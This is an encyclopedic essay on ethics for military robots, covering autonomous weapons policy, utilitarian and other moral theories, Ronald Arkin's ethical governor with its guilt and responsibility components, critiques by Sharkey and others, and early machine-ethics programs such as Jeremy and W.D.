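# Ethics for military robots and the objection from the ethics of care

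## Military robots and the moral theories applied to them

Military robots are powered machines that do work soldiers would otherwise do, from carrying loads and defusing bombs to watching borders and attacking targets. Since the mid-2000s, a fairly small group of engineers and philosophers, some of them with military funding, has tried to build moral rules and moral reasoning into the armed ones. Critics object that the result is a utilitarian calculation of lives and damage that leaves out relationships between people, which the ethics of care puts at the centre of morality. Whether they are right depends partly on how the machines work and partly on what the moral theories claim.

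### What the machines do

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. They used "thinks" to cover fairly modest abilities. The Predator, an aircraft flown remotely by a crew, qualifies because it does some of its own navigating, but a remote-controlled toy car does not, because its operator controls everything. Most of the work they describe is dull or dangerous rather than lethal, such as flying long reconnaissance missions, taking samples after a nuclear or chemical attack, and carrying the wounded out of a combat zone. Bomb disposal was the great success of those years. Citing news reports, they wrote that the United States had over 5,000 robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs by 2007. They also noted that the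 Pentagon's long-range plan for unmanned systems, published in 2007, did not contain the word "ethics".

Flying machines have since become more prominent. Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Some drop bombs and return, while others, called loitering munitions, carry a warhead and circle over an area until a target appears, then dive into it. The Pentagon wants many more such machines. A memo made public by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new command for them to be ready to start work.

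### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Someone gives the weapon an area, a period of time and a description of what to attack, such as a certain radar signal or the shape and heat of a tank. Its sensors collect data, its software compares the data with the description, and the weapon attacks when the match is good enough. The person who activated it may therefore not know which target it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1990s, flies at any enemy radar whose signal it picks up.

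A remotely operated drone falls outside the definition if a human makes every decision about targets and force. Other cases are less clear. Many drones in Ukraine carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Such a drone meets the definition if its software can switch to another target on the way, but not if it only steers towards the one the operator picked. International bodies have no agreed definition to settle such cases, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That seems sensible for questions of ethics, because any moral reasoning a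 machine does will take place in that software.

It is unclear how much autonomy the US military intends to give AI. In April 2026 it approved an unpublished targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a human initiates them. A Pentagon official said in response that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements appear in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, and they are compatible if the official was describing only present systems.

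The official rules leave room for that future. The main American policy, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). That phrase does not require a person to approve each strike, and the official in charge of the revision told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that the directive prohibits no particular weapon system. However, senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and deployment unless an exemption applies, as Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* explains. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within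 90 days and a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), but the new text was still not public in late September. At the UN, states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group agreed in September 2026 on elements for a possible instrument. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that American and Russian diplomats had first led a revision that cut a duty to take ethical considerations into account and a human review of AI-selected targets before an attack, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*. In November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two years to develop the instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack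 of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

### The rules of war that engineers encode

With no special treaty in force, autonomous weapons come under the same law of war as every other weapon, and that law is where most engineers start. Lin and colleagues thought this made the task smaller. Nobody needs to build a truly ethical robot, they argued, if it is enough to program one that obeys the laws of war and its rules of engagement, the orders that tell a particular force when it may shoot. (They added that this may be less simple than it sounds.)

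Three rules matter most. Distinction permits attacks on fighters but not on civilians. For example, a gunner may shoot the soldier at a checkpoint but not the baker who sells him bread. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm one should expect from it is excessive compared with the military advantage, so a commander may not destroy an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof. Military necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires. An army that has to stop a convoy may blow up the bridge ahead of it but not burn the village beside the bridge.

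Distinction and proportionality pose different problems for a programmer. Distinction requires sorting lawful targets from unlawful ones, and the hard part is perception, since a civilian can carry a rifle and a surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target. Proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. The law does not specify how to weigh dead civilians against destroyed radar stations, so someone has to supply a rate or leave the comparison to a human. Proportionality resembles utilitarianism but differs from it in two ways. The deaths of enemy fighters do not count against an attack, and an attack can pass the test even if another course would do more good, though other rules may still forbid it.

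### Utilitarianism and its rivals

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) write in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of attempts to build ethical machines, that for consequentialists an action is good if it maximises well-being or utility. This is a usable shorthand, but it combines several ideas that philosophers usually keep separate, and the distinctions between them matter in the debate over military robots.

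Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. It combines four claims. First, only results matter, so a killing or a broken promise has no moral weight apart from its consequences. Second, the results that matter are well-being, meaning how good or bad lives are for those who live them. A general who ranks outcomes by territory gained also looks only at results, but he is not a utilitarian. Third, well-being can be added across people, so many modest benefits can outweigh one terrible loss. Fourth, everyone counts equally, so an enemy conscript's well-being has the same weight as a comrade's. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, an officer who adds up expected deaths but counts those on his own side double accepts the third claim and rejects the fourth.

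The theory fits into one line of mathematics, which is part of its appeal to engineers. Suppose that an act $a$ leads to outcome $s$ with probability $p(s \mid a)$, and that $w_i(s)$ is the well-being of person $i$ in that outcome. The utilitarian picks the act with the highest value of

$$\sum_s p(s \mid a) \sum_i w_i(s).$$

The formula includes all four claims. Only outcomes appear in it, $w$ stands for well-being, the inner sum runs over persons, and $w_i$ has no coefficient that would make one person count for more than another. People call this way of choosing a utilitarian calculus.

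Deontological theories hold that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results. In a machine, such a prohibition becomes a hard constraint, a rule that no benefit can outweigh. Many deontologists, however, allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. Virtue ethicists begin with character and hold that the right act is roughly what a brave, just and humane person would do in the circumstances.

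These moral theories can lead to very different conclusions about the same case. Suppose four soldiers are hiding behind enemy lines when two unarmed shepherds walk into their position. The soldiers cannot take the shepherds along or hold them. If they let them go, there is a probability $p$ that the shepherds will report them and all four soldiers will die.

A utilitarian who counts only these six lives compares the two certain deaths from killing the shepherds with the $4p$ expected deaths from releasing them, and so favors killing when $p$ is above one half. Most utilitarians would also count other effects, such as the grief of the families and the anger of the next village, which could well reverse the answer. A rule utilitarian would instead ask which general rule for soldiers has the best results. Frightened people probably overestimate $p$, so a flat ban on killing civilians may save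 more lives over many such encounters than letting each squad make its own calculation.

For a deontologist, the value of $p$ doesn't matter. The shepherds are civilians who threaten nobody with violence, and killing them on purpose is wrong even if sparing them leads to four deaths. The legal principle of distinction also prohibits killing them. A virtue ethicist would most likely let them go too, because courage includes accepting danger rather than shifting it onto the helpless, and a humane soldier would not treat two herdsmen as merely a security risk to be removed. Although this judgement is easy to understand, it is very hard to write down as an instruction.

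Two of these routes can lead to the same code, so a robot's program does not always show which moral theory its designer followed. It might include the rule "Never fire at a civilian" because the designer is a deontologist, or because the designer has worked out that the rule saves lives.

The ethics of care is an approach to morality that starts from relationships, dependence and response to particular people's needs. It owes much to the psychologist Carol Gilligan's research on how people talk about moral conflicts. Its proponents ask how the people in a situation are related and who depends on whom before anyone adds up benefits or looks for a rule that treats everyone alike.

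### Getting a theory into a machine

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines act on moral rules, values or judgements of their own. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify its methods using a division that Allen and others proposed in 2005. In top-down design, people write the rules. They might forbid the weapon to fire at medical vehicles, define what counts as one, and have the software check every proposed shot against the rule. Anyone can inspect such a rule afterwards, but it works only in situations its writers thought of, and only if the sensors can tell an ambulance from a delivery van. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples. Engineers collect many situations and people's verdicts on them, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match. The program can then respond to cases that no one wrote a rule for, but it will also copy the mistakes of the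 people who supplied the verdicts, and it may be difficult to find out exactly what it has learned. Hybrid designs combine the two methods, for instance with learned software that recognises the ambulance and a written rule against firing at it.

The choice of method does not determine the choice of moral theory. A programmer can write the utilitarian formula into a machine from the top down as easily as a list of prohibitions. A machine that learns from human verdicts may pick up a jumble of theories, or something that matches none of them.

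Not every machine that affects lives uses ethics to do so. The philosopher James Moor distinguished four levels of agent, which Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate with examples. An ethical-impact agent only has moral effects, like an assembly-line robot that replaces a worker. An implicit ethical agent contains no moral statements, but its designers have built it to be safe; an aircraft's autopilot is the standard example. An explicit ethical agent uses moral knowledge or reasoning in its decisions, so its programming or reasoning process contains moral premises. A full ethical agent makes moral judgements and can justify them, and humans are currently the only accepted examples. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent and that it is debatable whether an autopilot is an agent at all.

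This classification still sorts military machines fairly well. A bomb-disposal robot has moral effects, most of them good, but no moral premises. A missile that destroys itself when it loses its target is safer because its designers thought about bystanders, but its software contains nothing about them. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is a software component that checks a robot's proposed lethal act and blocks it if it would break a rule. It belongs among the explicit agents because its program contains the prohibitions and the robot's permission to fire depends on them.

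## How Arkin's ethical governor decides whether a robot may fire

The roboticist Ronald Arkin led the three-year project at the Georgia Institute of Technology that produced the ethical governor. The US Army Research Office funded the project from 2006. Arkin received $300,000, which he told *Communications of the ACM* was far less than any of his earlier defence grants. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described the aim as an artificial "conscience" that would hold an autonomous robot to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. No other design for an ethical weapon is documented as thoroughly. The team published the algorithm, the numbers it ran on and its test results, so outsiders can check what the machine would do and why.

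Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. The robot already has a controller that decides what to do next. The ethical governor sits between that controller and the weapons. It never proposes an attack of its own. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, put its task formally. Let $\rho$ be the proposed lethal act, $P$ the set of ethically acceptable lethal acts, and $\varnothing$ the act of doing nothing. The governor's output is then

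$$G(\rho)=\begin{cases}\rho & \text{if } \rho\in P,\\ \varnothing \text{ or an acceptable alternative} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is simple enough, and all the difficulty lies in working out whether $\rho$ belongs to $P$.

### One proposed shot, step by step

Suppose a drone's sensors detect a group of vehicles and its controller proposes to attack them. The perceptual system must give each possible target a class (such as combatant or noncombatant) and a certainty score $\lambda$. Before the mission, people set a threshold $\tau$ for each class. If the threshold for an enemy vehicle were 0.95 and the score were 0.90, the drone could not fire. It might instead fly closer to get a better view, which Arkin and colleagues contrast with "shooting first and asking questions later".

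The governor then turns information from the robot's sensors, the mission orders and outside intelligence into short statements that are either true or false. Typical statements are that the target is inside a kill zone (an area planners have marked for attacks) or that it is near a medical facility. The software produces a new set of statements each time the controller proposes an action.

The governor checks prohibitions first. Each is a record containing its legal origin, a plain-English explanation and a logical formula. The text of the record on cultural property forbids attacks on buildings dedicated to religion, art or science, and its formula is true if the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The formula is broader than the text because it protects anyone near the landmark as well as the landmark itself, a choice someone had to make when translating the law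 into code. Prohibitions are hard constraints, so if the formula of any active prohibition is true, the governor blocks the attack, however valuable the target.

Even if an attack breaks no prohibition, the governor allows it only when at least one obligation from the rules of engagement applies, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The robot therefore holds fire by default. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, explain that permission to kill is not enough. An obligation comes from orders that a person has read and accepted, so each killing can be traced to a human being.

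If $F_1,\dots,F_m$ are the active prohibitions and $O_1,\dots,O_n$ the active obligations, the whole test looks like this:

$$\text{fire} \iff (\lambda\ge\tau)\wedge\neg(F_1\vee\dots\vee F_m)\wedge(O_1\vee\dots\vee O_n)\wedge \text{proportionate}.$$

The governor has a separate branch for enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. It blocks the shot and signals friendly forces to take them prisoner.

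### The search for the least carnage

The last condition, proportionality, requires arithmetic. The traditional doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, if they are not disproportionate. The philosopher Michael Walzer thought this too lenient, and his principle of double intention also requires the attacker to try to reduce those deaths as far as possible. Arkin's team implemented this principle as a search over weapons and release positions for the option with the lowest value of a variable named "carnage".

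Carnage covers damage to buildings as well as casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. Arkin and colleagues write that the search minimises collateral damage "in a utilitarian manner". That seems a fair description of how the harm is added up, because the sum includes nothing about a civilian except that the person is a civilian. It seems to fit the rest of the search less well, because the search considers only attacks that break no prohibition and compares the total with the target's military importance, not with anyone's well-being. The published algorithm includes a step called "calculate carnage" but does not show how many ruined buildings equal one death.

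To run the search, the program needs to know what each weapon does. The team gave it these hypothetical figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius of harm to fighters | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
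| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

For every weapon, the radius for civilians is twice the radius for fighters. A blast is equally dangerous to both groups, so the difference is presumably a safety margin. The bomb is four and a half times as likely as the missile to succeed, but the area in which it may kill civilians is ten thousand times as large.

A second table sets how much collateral damage is acceptable. People give each target a level of military necessity from 1 to 5, and the program reads off the limit:

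| Level of military necessity | Most collateral damage the program accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | Any, including high |

This table simply stipulates the rate that the law of war leaves open. It doesn't define "low" or "high" as a number of deaths, and levels 3 and 4 are identical. Level 5 has no upper limit, but the prohibitions still apply, so hitting a hospital would be unacceptable even for a target of the highest importance.

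The program starts with the most effective weapon and checks the release positions from which it would neutralise the target. It discards any position that breaks a prohibition and, from the rest, selects the one that would cause the least carnage. If the carnage is within the limit for that level of necessity, the search ends. The program tries a less effective weapon only if the carnage exceeds the limit or no lawful position exists.

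The program therefore minimises carnage for each weapon but not across weapons. Suppose the bomb would kill two bystanders, the missile would kill none, and two deaths count as "low". For a target at level 2, the program drops the bomb without evaluating the missile. That might be defensible, given how rarely the missile works in this table, but Walzer's principle surely requires weighing the missile's lower chance of success against the two lives, and the program does not do this.

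### A funeral and a taxi

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions. In two of the tests, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a fixed route through two kill zones. It has authority to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks. Planners expect no important targets, so military necessity is set at level 2. The drone's controller proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, so any restraint has to come from the governor.

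In the first scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The scenario is based on a real event that the Associated Press reported in September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, the soldiers are inside a kill zone, and the drone has identified them beyond doubt. But the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition on targets near such landmarks applies. The governor blocks the attack and tells the human commander which rule forbade it, and the drone flies on.

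The program reached the same decision as the American commanders, but not because the men were mourning. Its evidence included statements that the target was a group of soldiers, that it was in a kill zone and that a cultural landmark was nearby. None of these statements referred to a burial or to mourners. The three prohibitions that the team lists as relevant to its demonstrations cover mission boundaries, cultural property and hospitals. If the same men had buried their comrade in an open field inside the kill zone, none of these prohibitions would have protected them. Soldiers who used the cemetery to set up a mortar would have had the same protection as the mourners.

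In the second scenario, the drone comes upon an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out an attack as such, and the drone is obliged to engage enemy convoys. The program picks the GBU-12 bomb and tries different release positions. One would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. No specific rule protects the apartment building, but damaging it would cause more harm than the target's importance allows. The program eventually finds a position that spares both buildings. The bomb may still kill the people in the taxi, but that harm is within the limit, so the drone may attack.

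The three places are protected differently. The hospital is safe at any level of necessity. The apartment building is safe from this attack because of the number of people in it. For a target at level 5, the limit would no longer protect the building, though the program would still prefer a position that spared it. The limit doesn't protect the people in the taxi because there are too few of them.

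The team's own figures cast doubt on this result. The program spares the apartment building by keeping it more than 500 ft from the impact, outside the range at which the bomb damages buildings. But according to the weapon table, the bomb endangers civilians up to 2,000 ft away. If the apartment building is closer than that, its residents are in danger even though the building itself would not be damaged. The scenario's description mentions only the taxi's occupants as potential deaths. The other residents may be far enough away, or the simulation may have counted people indoors as safe. A Hellfire missile would very likely have spared the taxi, since it endangers civilians only within 20 ft, but the program had already selected the bomb and stopped searching.

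### Guilt as a number

While the governor checks a shot beforehand, a component called the ethical adaptor responds to what the shot did. After an attack, the robot estimates the actual damage from its sensors and from reports by troops on the ground. It compares this figure, $d_i$, with the governor's forecast, $\hat d_i$, for each type of damage $i$. If $d_i-\hat d_i$ exceeds a set threshold, a variable called guilt goes up. Criticism from a human operator can raise it too. Arkin and colleagues borrowed the formula from a psychological model of how likely people are to feel guilty:

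$$\text{Guilt}=a\,(\beta-\theta),\qquad \beta=\sum_{k}\sigma_k\beta_k+\tau_0.$$

Here $\theta$ is the robot's guilt threshold and $\tau_0$ is an adjustment made by the operator. Each $\beta_k$ measures one kind of harm, and $\sigma_k$ is its weight. The factor $a$ is 1 when military necessity is low, 0.75 when it is medium and 0.5 when it is high.

In the demonstration, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and a nearby building is badly damaged. A civilian death has a weight of 1, civilian deaths beyond what necessity allows have a weight of 50 per step of misjudgement, and excessive damage to buildings has a weight of 25. With $\theta$ and $\tau_0$ left out, the calculation is

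$$0.75\,(2\times 1+1\times 50+1\times 25)=57.75.$$

This is enough to disable the helicopter's bombs for the rest of the mission. It attacks a second target with Hellfires, again kills more civilians than predicted, and reaches the maximum guilt of 100. All its weapons then shut down until an operator overrides the block or people review the mission, although the helicopter can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission. On a mission of high necessity, the first attack would have added only 38.5 to the helicopter's guilt.

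A friendly casualty has infinite weight, so a single one raises the robot's guilt to the maximum. This is remarkable in a system that critics accuse of treating everyone alike, and a strict utilitarian could not accept it. But Arkin and colleagues call these weights arbitrary placeholders, so it would be unfair to read a moral theory into them.

The trigger is also an odd model of guilt, because it responds to a mistaken forecast rather than to a death. If the governor had predicted that the people in the taxi would die, and they did, the self-assessment would add no guilt, although many soldiers would feel worst about those deaths.

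The team says that guilt here is only a variable and does not imply that the robot feels anything. The system has no variable for compassion. In the survey that Arkin ran in the project's first year, 59% of participants thought that sympathy would be beneficial in a military robot, against 49% for guilt. Only 11% of participants were women, and the typical participant was a young, well-educated American or Western European man who liked robots. The engineers modelled guilt anyway, because psychology had usable models of it and very few of compassion. They add that the laws of war already contain a good deal of compassion, for civilians and the wounded among others, so a robot that strictly follows those laws shows it. This is true of the robot's conduct in cases the laws foresee, but the robot still has no way of responding to suffering they leave out.

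### Who answers for the shot

Before a mission, a further component, the responsibility advisor, checks whether the operator has authority and when he or she last trained. The operator picks a mission and reads and accepts each of its obligations in turn. The program then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the training. Finally, the operator types his or her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

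The advisor also handles overrides. The final permission to fire is the exclusive or of the governor's decision and the operator's intervention, so an intervention always reverses the decision. One person can stop an attack immediately. To force an attack that the governor has blocked, two authorised people must confirm it after reading which rules they are about to break, and a record goes to military lawyers. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan also want the record to go to international authorities. They concede that it may be wiser to leave out the option to force an attack, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

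Arkin, Wagner and Duncan intend the advisor as an answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could justly be blamed for a war crime by an autonomous robot. The commander would be the obvious candidate, but Sparrow thought it unfair to hold a person responsible for a machine's own choices. They reply that the problem is solvable if people explicitly accept responsibility at every stage. Their procedure does make it easier to find out who agreed to what. But whether it is fair to blame that person depends on how well he or she could foresee the robot's behaviour, and recording a name does little to improve that. Their stronger point is that the robot's rules are written down and do not change during a mission, so an operator can at least study them in advance. Arkin and his colleagues rule out opaque learning methods in the ethical components for the same reason.

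The design has one more part, ethical behavioural control. According to Park's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book, it limits the controller itself so that unethical acts never come up as options. Arkin's final report lists prototypes of the governor, the advisor and the guilt mechanism, but not of this part.

### What the governor needs from other machines

The most damaging technical objection is that the governor relies on other systems for the hardest part, which is identifying the target. Given the information that the target is an enemy convoy, it applies its rules correctly. Noel Sharkey, a British professor of artificial intelligence who wants a ban on such weapons, makes this objection in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends on information from systems nobody has built yet. By itself it cannot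 distinguish a baby from a wounded soldier. He adds that better cameras would not be enough, because the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could use. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which leaves the matter to common sense.

Arkin and colleagues state the governor's dependence on reliable target recognition as an assumption, and admit that such recognition was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expect machines to overtake people eventually because of faster processing, a wider range of sensors, and networks that combine views from many positions. Sharkey thought that even limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to fifty years. This looks too pessimistic now that cheap drones in Ukraine can home in on a vehicle by themselves, but recognising a vehicle is far easier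 than recognising that its driver has given up. Sparrow has pointed out that the literature almost entirely neglected whether autonomous weapons can recognise surrender. Without an answer, the governor's branch for taking prisoners is useless.

Sharkey also claims that the governor has no inference engine. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the prototype contains a logic interpreter that checks the statements against the rules. But he is right that the governor cannot do the open-ended reasoning a soldier uses to work out that a man with a rifle is guarding sheep.

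Sharkey's more fundamental objection concerns proportionality. He distinguishes an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to minimise collateral damage, and he notes that the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. If a careful choice of bomb meant that a strike near a school of 200 children would kill only fifty of them, the software would have worked as intended, but the strike might still be an outrage. Sharkey holds that only an accountable human commander can make this judgement.

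The governor answers the hard problem with the necessity table, but people supply the level of necessity, and the team made up the limits. This could be seen as a strength, since it keeps the gravest judgement with humans and forces them to write it down. But they have to make that judgement before the mission, when nobody knows about the taxi.

The numbers are generally invented, as the team says repeatedly. Arkin and colleagues suggest that engineers could later set many of the adaptor's values through simulation or machine learning. They also argue that a robot that can stop using its weapons after an unexpectedly bad outcome is better than one that cannot. This is reasonable, but no simulation can determine how to weigh civilian deaths against destroyed convoys, because that is not an empirical question.

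The tests show that the code does what its designers intended in situations they constructed. They do not measure whether the system would save lives. The feasibility test of the responsibility advisor was even more modest, with one of the experimenters playing a naive user. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan said that further experiments would examine whether operators follow the laws of war better with the advisor than without it. We would learn far more from such a comparison, for both the governor and the advisor, than from more demonstrations.

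### Law, conscience and the thermostat

Some critics would object even if every component worked. Sharkey borrows the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that researchers give programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believe the programs do what the names say. McDermott suggested calling such a program "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Arkin's "guilt" and "ethical governor" would be less convincing under names like that.

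Sharkey compares the robot to a thermostat. In the example, a care home owner saves money by letting the residents freeze, until the authorities make him install a thermostat with a fixed safe setting. The people who insisted on the thermostat acted ethically, but nobody would call the thermostat itself ethical. The comparison slightly understates what the governor can do, because a thermostat holds no rule about how to treat the elderly and cannot report which rule it has applied. But Sharkey's main point, that humans made all the moral decisions and the machine carries them out, still holds.

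*Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, a philosophical critique, rejects the comparison with Watt's steam-engine governor. It argues that Watt's governor involved no clash of interests, but that the designers and operators of an armed robot have one, which makes effective control impossible. A mill owner gains nothing from an engine that runs fast enough to break, but an army under pressure may well want to fire more than the rules allow. The override for blocked attacks is evidence for this worry. Still, "impossible" seems too strong. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that armies have their own reasons to obey the laws of war, such as avoiding war-crimes charges and keeping up morale, and they already spend a lot of effort on rules that restrain their soldiers.

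The same critique objects that the governor equates law with morality and leaves no room for conscience and dissent. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan do give the robot a form of dissent, as they say it should unequivocally refuse an unethical order. But it can refuse only when an order breaks one of its stored rules, whereas a soldier can also refuse a lawful order because she finds it shameful. OxPol, a politics blog at Oxford, similarly complains that the outcome of a calculation replaces human judgement at the moment of killing. A defender could answer that the judgement has only moved to the people who write the rules. Those people would have to foresee a great deal, and *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* warns that they may work out of public view.

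In comments published with Park's synopsis, the lawyer Philip Alston called the idea of turning the laws of war into "programmable formulae" far more problematic than Arkin suggests. Sarah Knuckey, also a lawyer, was more sympathetic but pointed to a decade of heated argument over what basic concepts such as distinction mean. Someone has to settle a rule's meaning before it can be encoded, and an engineer can easily do this by accident while writing the code, as happened with the formula for cultural property.

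### After the Army grant

Arkin handed in the project in 2009 and, by his own account, got "little or no feedback" from the Defense Department. He did not know whether it planned to use the architecture. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, an article in Dakota Digital Review, advises readers not to dwell on the architecture because some of it is already dated, though it praises his case for autonomous weapons.

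The ideas developed in two directions, one of them outside the military. Arkin told Robohub that he believed the framework could also govern service robots, and Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) describe in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* a civilian project on how a robot might reconcile ethical theories that recommend different actions.

The other was again funded by the Pentagon, through its research agency DARPA. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, including two from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, proposes a way to grade autonomous weapons before anyone deploys them. Its worked example reuses the convoy, the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. This time the software runs many simulated variants of the mission and scores how the weapon behaves, rather than controlling it.

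The paper, which dates from 2024 or later, also concedes that the law of war does not cover every ethical concern. It adds concerns about honour, the "hearts and minds" of the population after the war, and dilemmas such as whether to shoot at a child soldier when the law would allow it. The proposed scheme gives a weapon a number for legal compliance (0 if it is illegal, 1 if it meets the legal minimum) and optional letters for further ethical capabilities, such as A for double intention and B for honour.

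## Other ways engineers have tried to teach machines right from wrong

The ethical governor decides only whether a robot may carry out an attack that its controller has proposed. Most other projects in machine ethics have tried to make a machine choose between several courses of action, often with no weapon involved. *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), a Tufts University press release about research for the US Navy, provides a useful test case. A robot is carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital when it meets a marine with a fractured leg. It works out that bleeding inside the thigh could kill him unless it applies traction, a steady pull on the leg that will cause him intense pain. The robot can stop and treat him or go on to the hospital. The methods below handle this choice very differently and don't all give the same answer.

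### Adding up pleasure

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson started with utilitarianism. Their program Jeremy takes its name from Jeremy Bentham, one of the theory's founders. As Anderson, Anderson and Armen explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), the user names everyone whom an action affects and estimates how pleasant or unpleasant it would be for each of them, and how likely that is. Jeremy converts the first estimate into a value $v$ of 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the second into a likelihood $p$ of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It then recommends the action $a$ with the highest total over all persons $i$:

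$$U(a)=\sum_i v_i(a)\,p_i(a).$$

Suppose that the marine would very likely be very glad of the treatment, despite the pain, and would very likely suffer badly without it. Each patient at the hospital would very likely get some relief from a prompt delivery, and a delay is somewhat likely to cause each of them some discomfort. The estimates are invented, but they show how the sum works:

| | Robot stops | Robot carries on |
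|---|---|---|
| Marine | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 |
| Each patient | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Total with two patients | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total with three patients | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The robot stops for the marine if two patients are waiting but not if three are. In the second case he will probably die so that three people can have moderate relief, although his danger is the same in both. Many critics of utilitarianism object to adding up benefits in this way. But part of the problem is Jeremy's crude scale, on which losing one's life counts only twice as much as some discomfort. The Andersons have also published a fuller formula that multiplies by how long the pleasure lasts, which Jeremy's input screen has no field for. Under that formula, if the effect on the marine lasted 10,000 days and the effect on each patient lasted one day, the robot would leave him only if more than 24,000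 patients were waiting.

Jeremy counts everyone equally, but the arithmetic does not require this. Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, gives each person in the sum a weight. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while an altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. An army could double the marine's weight because he is a comrade, though the sum would then no longer be utilitarian. With three patients waiting, the robot would then stop, because stopping would score 1.7 and not stopping would score −0.8.

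Anderson and colleagues thought that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person, given the same data, because it does the arithmetic strictly and can be impartial and consider every option. But they rejected the theory because, they wrote, most ethicists believe it can violate individual rights, for instance by permitting the killing of one unimportant person to save five important ones. Other engineers also began with utilitarianism. The contents of the 2005 symposium on machine ethics held by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, list a paper on the Utilibot, a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, and the Andersons' paper on their first two programs (AAAI, 2005).

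### Weighing duties against one another

The second of those programs, W.D., is named after the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have seven duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve ourselves. Each duty holds unless a stronger one overrides it. The first three depend on what has happened between particular people, and Jeremy has no input for such facts.

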